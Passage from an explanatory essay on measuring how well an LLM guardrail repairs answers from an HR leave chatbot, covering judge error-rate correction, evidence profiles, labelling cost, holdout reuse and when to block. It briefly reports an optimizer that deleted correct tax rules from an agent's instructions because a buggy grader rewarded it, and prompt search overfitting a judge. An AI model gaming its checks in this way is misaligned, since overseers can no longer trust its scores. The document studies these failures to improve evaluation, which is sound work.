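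Reusing *g* and *b* for a different system is also risky. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions, and its *g* − *b* was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In these tests, a comparison that used the same error rates for both models could rank the better one lower with high confidence. A company comparing its guardrail with blind retrying should therefore measure *g* and *b* separately for each, and report both values of *g* − *b* with their uncertainty.

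*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction on a large scale. GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The researchers measured its error rates on 164 pairs, with *g* = 0.871 and *b* = 0.032, and applied them to 65,704 pairs. They allowed for chance errors in both sets, but still had to assume that GPT-5.4 was equally accurate on all 65,704.

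### Recording the evidence

Anyone reading the company's result needs to know what lies behind it. Wu and colleagues propose an evidence profile with five dimensions for judgments about patches, and it transfers easily to text. Here it is for the invented evaluation:

| Dimension | What to record | The leave chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Where each check came from, and whether its content or verdicts reached the rewriter | The rewriter saw the logic engine's objections but nothing from the judge or the HR officers |
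| Behavioural scope | Which requirements and situations the checks cover | Eligibility and notice for parental leave, but not pay or other kinds of leave |
| Oracle basis and dependence | Who or what decides the right answer, and what it shares with the rewriter | The officers used the handbook; the judge is built on the same model as the rewriter, so they may share errors |
| Execution integrity | What actually ran, including errors and skipped checks | All 400 cases ran; logs separate "valid" answers from those the engine couldn't translate |
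| Label adjudication | How reviewers decided, where they disagreed and what stayed uncertain | Two officers, written rules, known good and bad controls, 6 uncertain labels |

Wu and colleagues warn against adding the dimensions into a single score, since strength on one doesn't make up for weakness on another. The first row would change if the company tried ten rewriting prompts and kept the one the judge scored highest, because the judge would no longer be a held-out check. Wu and colleagues have not yet tested whether different people would fill in the same profile the same way.

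Their reporting protocol adds the details that somebody would need to check or repeat the evaluation:

| Record | Entry for the leave chatbot |
|---|---|
| Task and exposure | Handbook and model versions; the written goal; all feedback the rewriter received |
| Candidate production | Up to three attempts, stopping at the first pass; total rewrites, time and computing cost |
| Test inventory | Three variables and their rules in the loop; judge, yes-or-no program and human review held out |
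| Execution record | Every verdict, retry, timeout and untranslated sentence |
| Adjudication | For each bad rewrite, the handbook sentence it contradicts or the missing information |
| Aggregate results | 400 flagged, 380 passed, 100 sampled; 62 correct, 14 residual violations, 18 lost content, 6 uncertain; reviewers' hours |

### Cost and smaller versions

If two officers each review 100 rewrites and spend five minutes on each one, the review takes about 17 hours of their combined time. Doing the same for blind retrying and deletion brings the total to about 50 hours. Blocking and the stock answer need almost no labels.

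The held-out checks can be slow because no user is waiting for them. AI Evals FAQ's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs*, a guide for developers, points out that a guardrail has to finish before the user sees the answer, while an evaluator can run afterwards. A judge that takes a minute to read the handbook may therefore be ideal for held-out checks even if it is too slow to use as a guardrail.

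A company needs four times as many labels to halve the margin of error. A sample of 25 rewrites has a margin of nearly 20 points, and even if all 25 are correct, the failure rate could still be 11%. A small team would do better to read 25 rewrites alongside the results of plain deletion and list the faults it finds, without quoting a failure rate.

Wahi's experience supports that advice. On the largest set, of 100 cases, a round of tuning raised the score by 11.1 points on the 81 development cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases, which is reasonable evidence of a real gain. Most of the other sets had only four to eight held-out cases, so a single case could change the score by 12 to 25 points. Small sets also make judges look better than they are. One judge agreed with the reference scores on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune its instructions, but on only 51.9% of the full set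 of 54. A company should therefore measure *g* and *b* on cases that were not used to write the judge's prompt.

Sometimes privacy rules prevent anyone from reading users' messages. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner and Akpinar (2026) used messages that people could read to train or prompt models, which then predicted whether a guardrail had judged unreadable messages correctly. This improved accuracy by up to 25 percentage points, but the results varied sharply between guardrails and datasets. A company under such rules could also have volunteers ask the chatbot questions and label the answers, though their questions may differ from those of real employees.

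### When a held-out check wears out

If a developer reads the 14 residual violations, fixes the prompt and runs the same 400 cases again, those cases no longer count as held out, and the second result will probably be too good.

Limiting what developers learn from the check slows this down. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduced a method that lets an analyst query the held-out data only through a program that restricts the answers. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) goes further for AI systems that improve themselves. The system learns only whether each new version was accepted, and the method accounts for the information that even those decisions reveal.

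It isn't clear how quickly reuse makes held-out data unreliable in practice. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites studies in which researchers built new versions of two heavily used image benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on one and 11% to 14% on the other, but mostly because the new images differed from the old ones, not because years of reuse had led to overfitting. This is reassuring for a team that looks at a score a few times a year, but it is weaker evidence about a program that tries hundreds of prompts against a judge, as in Wahi's keyword case.

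It is reasonable to keep using a test set while developers see only its overall score, and to move it to the development data once someone reads its failures and acts on them. The company could prepare three sets at the start and open one for each major release. The new sets need fresh requests, because rewording the old ones would test much the same thing.

### Asking or blocking instead

The labels also help the company decide whether to deliver rewrites at all. As with retrying, the answer depends on *c*, the harm of a bad answer divided by the benefit of a good one. Delivering rewrites is better than blocking only if *c* is below the ratio of correct repairs to bad ones. That ratio is about 1.6 (62 to 38) if the six uncertain rewrites count as bad, and about 2.1 (68 to 32) if they count as correct. A missed leave deadline could easily do more than twice as much harm as a correct answer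 does good, which would favour blocking.

But that calculation assumes "Please ask HR" is as harmful as a wrong deadline. If the 18 rewrites with lost content are only unhelpful, they do no more harm than a block. Counting their harm as zero leaves between 14 and 20 bad repairs and raises the break-even value to between 3.1 and 4.9. The company should read those 18 before deciding, since an employee can also lose her leave when a rewrite silently drops the notice period.

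Whether to deliver a repair may depend on the type of fault. If the rewriter usually corrects wrong statements about eligibility but tends to invent an employee's length of service, the company can deliver the eligibility repairs and ask the employee for their length of service. It can evaluate asking in the same way, by labelling the final answer after the employee replies and counting the employees who give up.

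### Slow labels and disputed goals

Human labeling is slow, and developers may change a guardrail every week, but the company only needs labels for a random sample of outputs for each major change. A judge can monitor outputs in the weeks between as long as people regularly check its error rates.

The objection that reviewers disagree and make mistakes is harder to answer. The controls at least make it possible to measure the problem, because the same formula applies to human reviewers, who are also imperfect judges. Suppose the HR officers accept 90% of the known good answers and 10% of the planted bad ones. Their 62% acceptance rate then becomes (0.62 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 65%. If they accept 30% of the bad ones, it becomes 53%. This correction works only if the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

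People may also disagree about the goal itself. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) examines 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of a safety filter. The filter was actually wrong in 66.6% of these cases. In 19.4% the benchmark's label was wrong, and in 18.1% the benchmark and the developers' written policy disagreed about what should count as harmful. (Some cases had two causes.) The developers needed the written policy to tell these disagreements apart from the filter's failures.

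Mistakes in the labels matter most when the labels guide further changes. In one of Wahi's systems, a software bug marked contracts with missing tax clauses as acceptable. The optimizer then removed the correct tax rules from the agent's instructions, because deleting them improved the score.

When people disagree about the goal, the company can report a result for each interpretation. Suppose all six uncertain rewrites say "apply about a month ahead". If the handbook's 30 days is a strict minimum, the six are wrong and the correct-repair rate is 59%. If HR accepts a day or two less, they are correct and the rate is 65%. The company can't settle which figure is right by collecting more labels, but the person responsible for the leave policy can decide.
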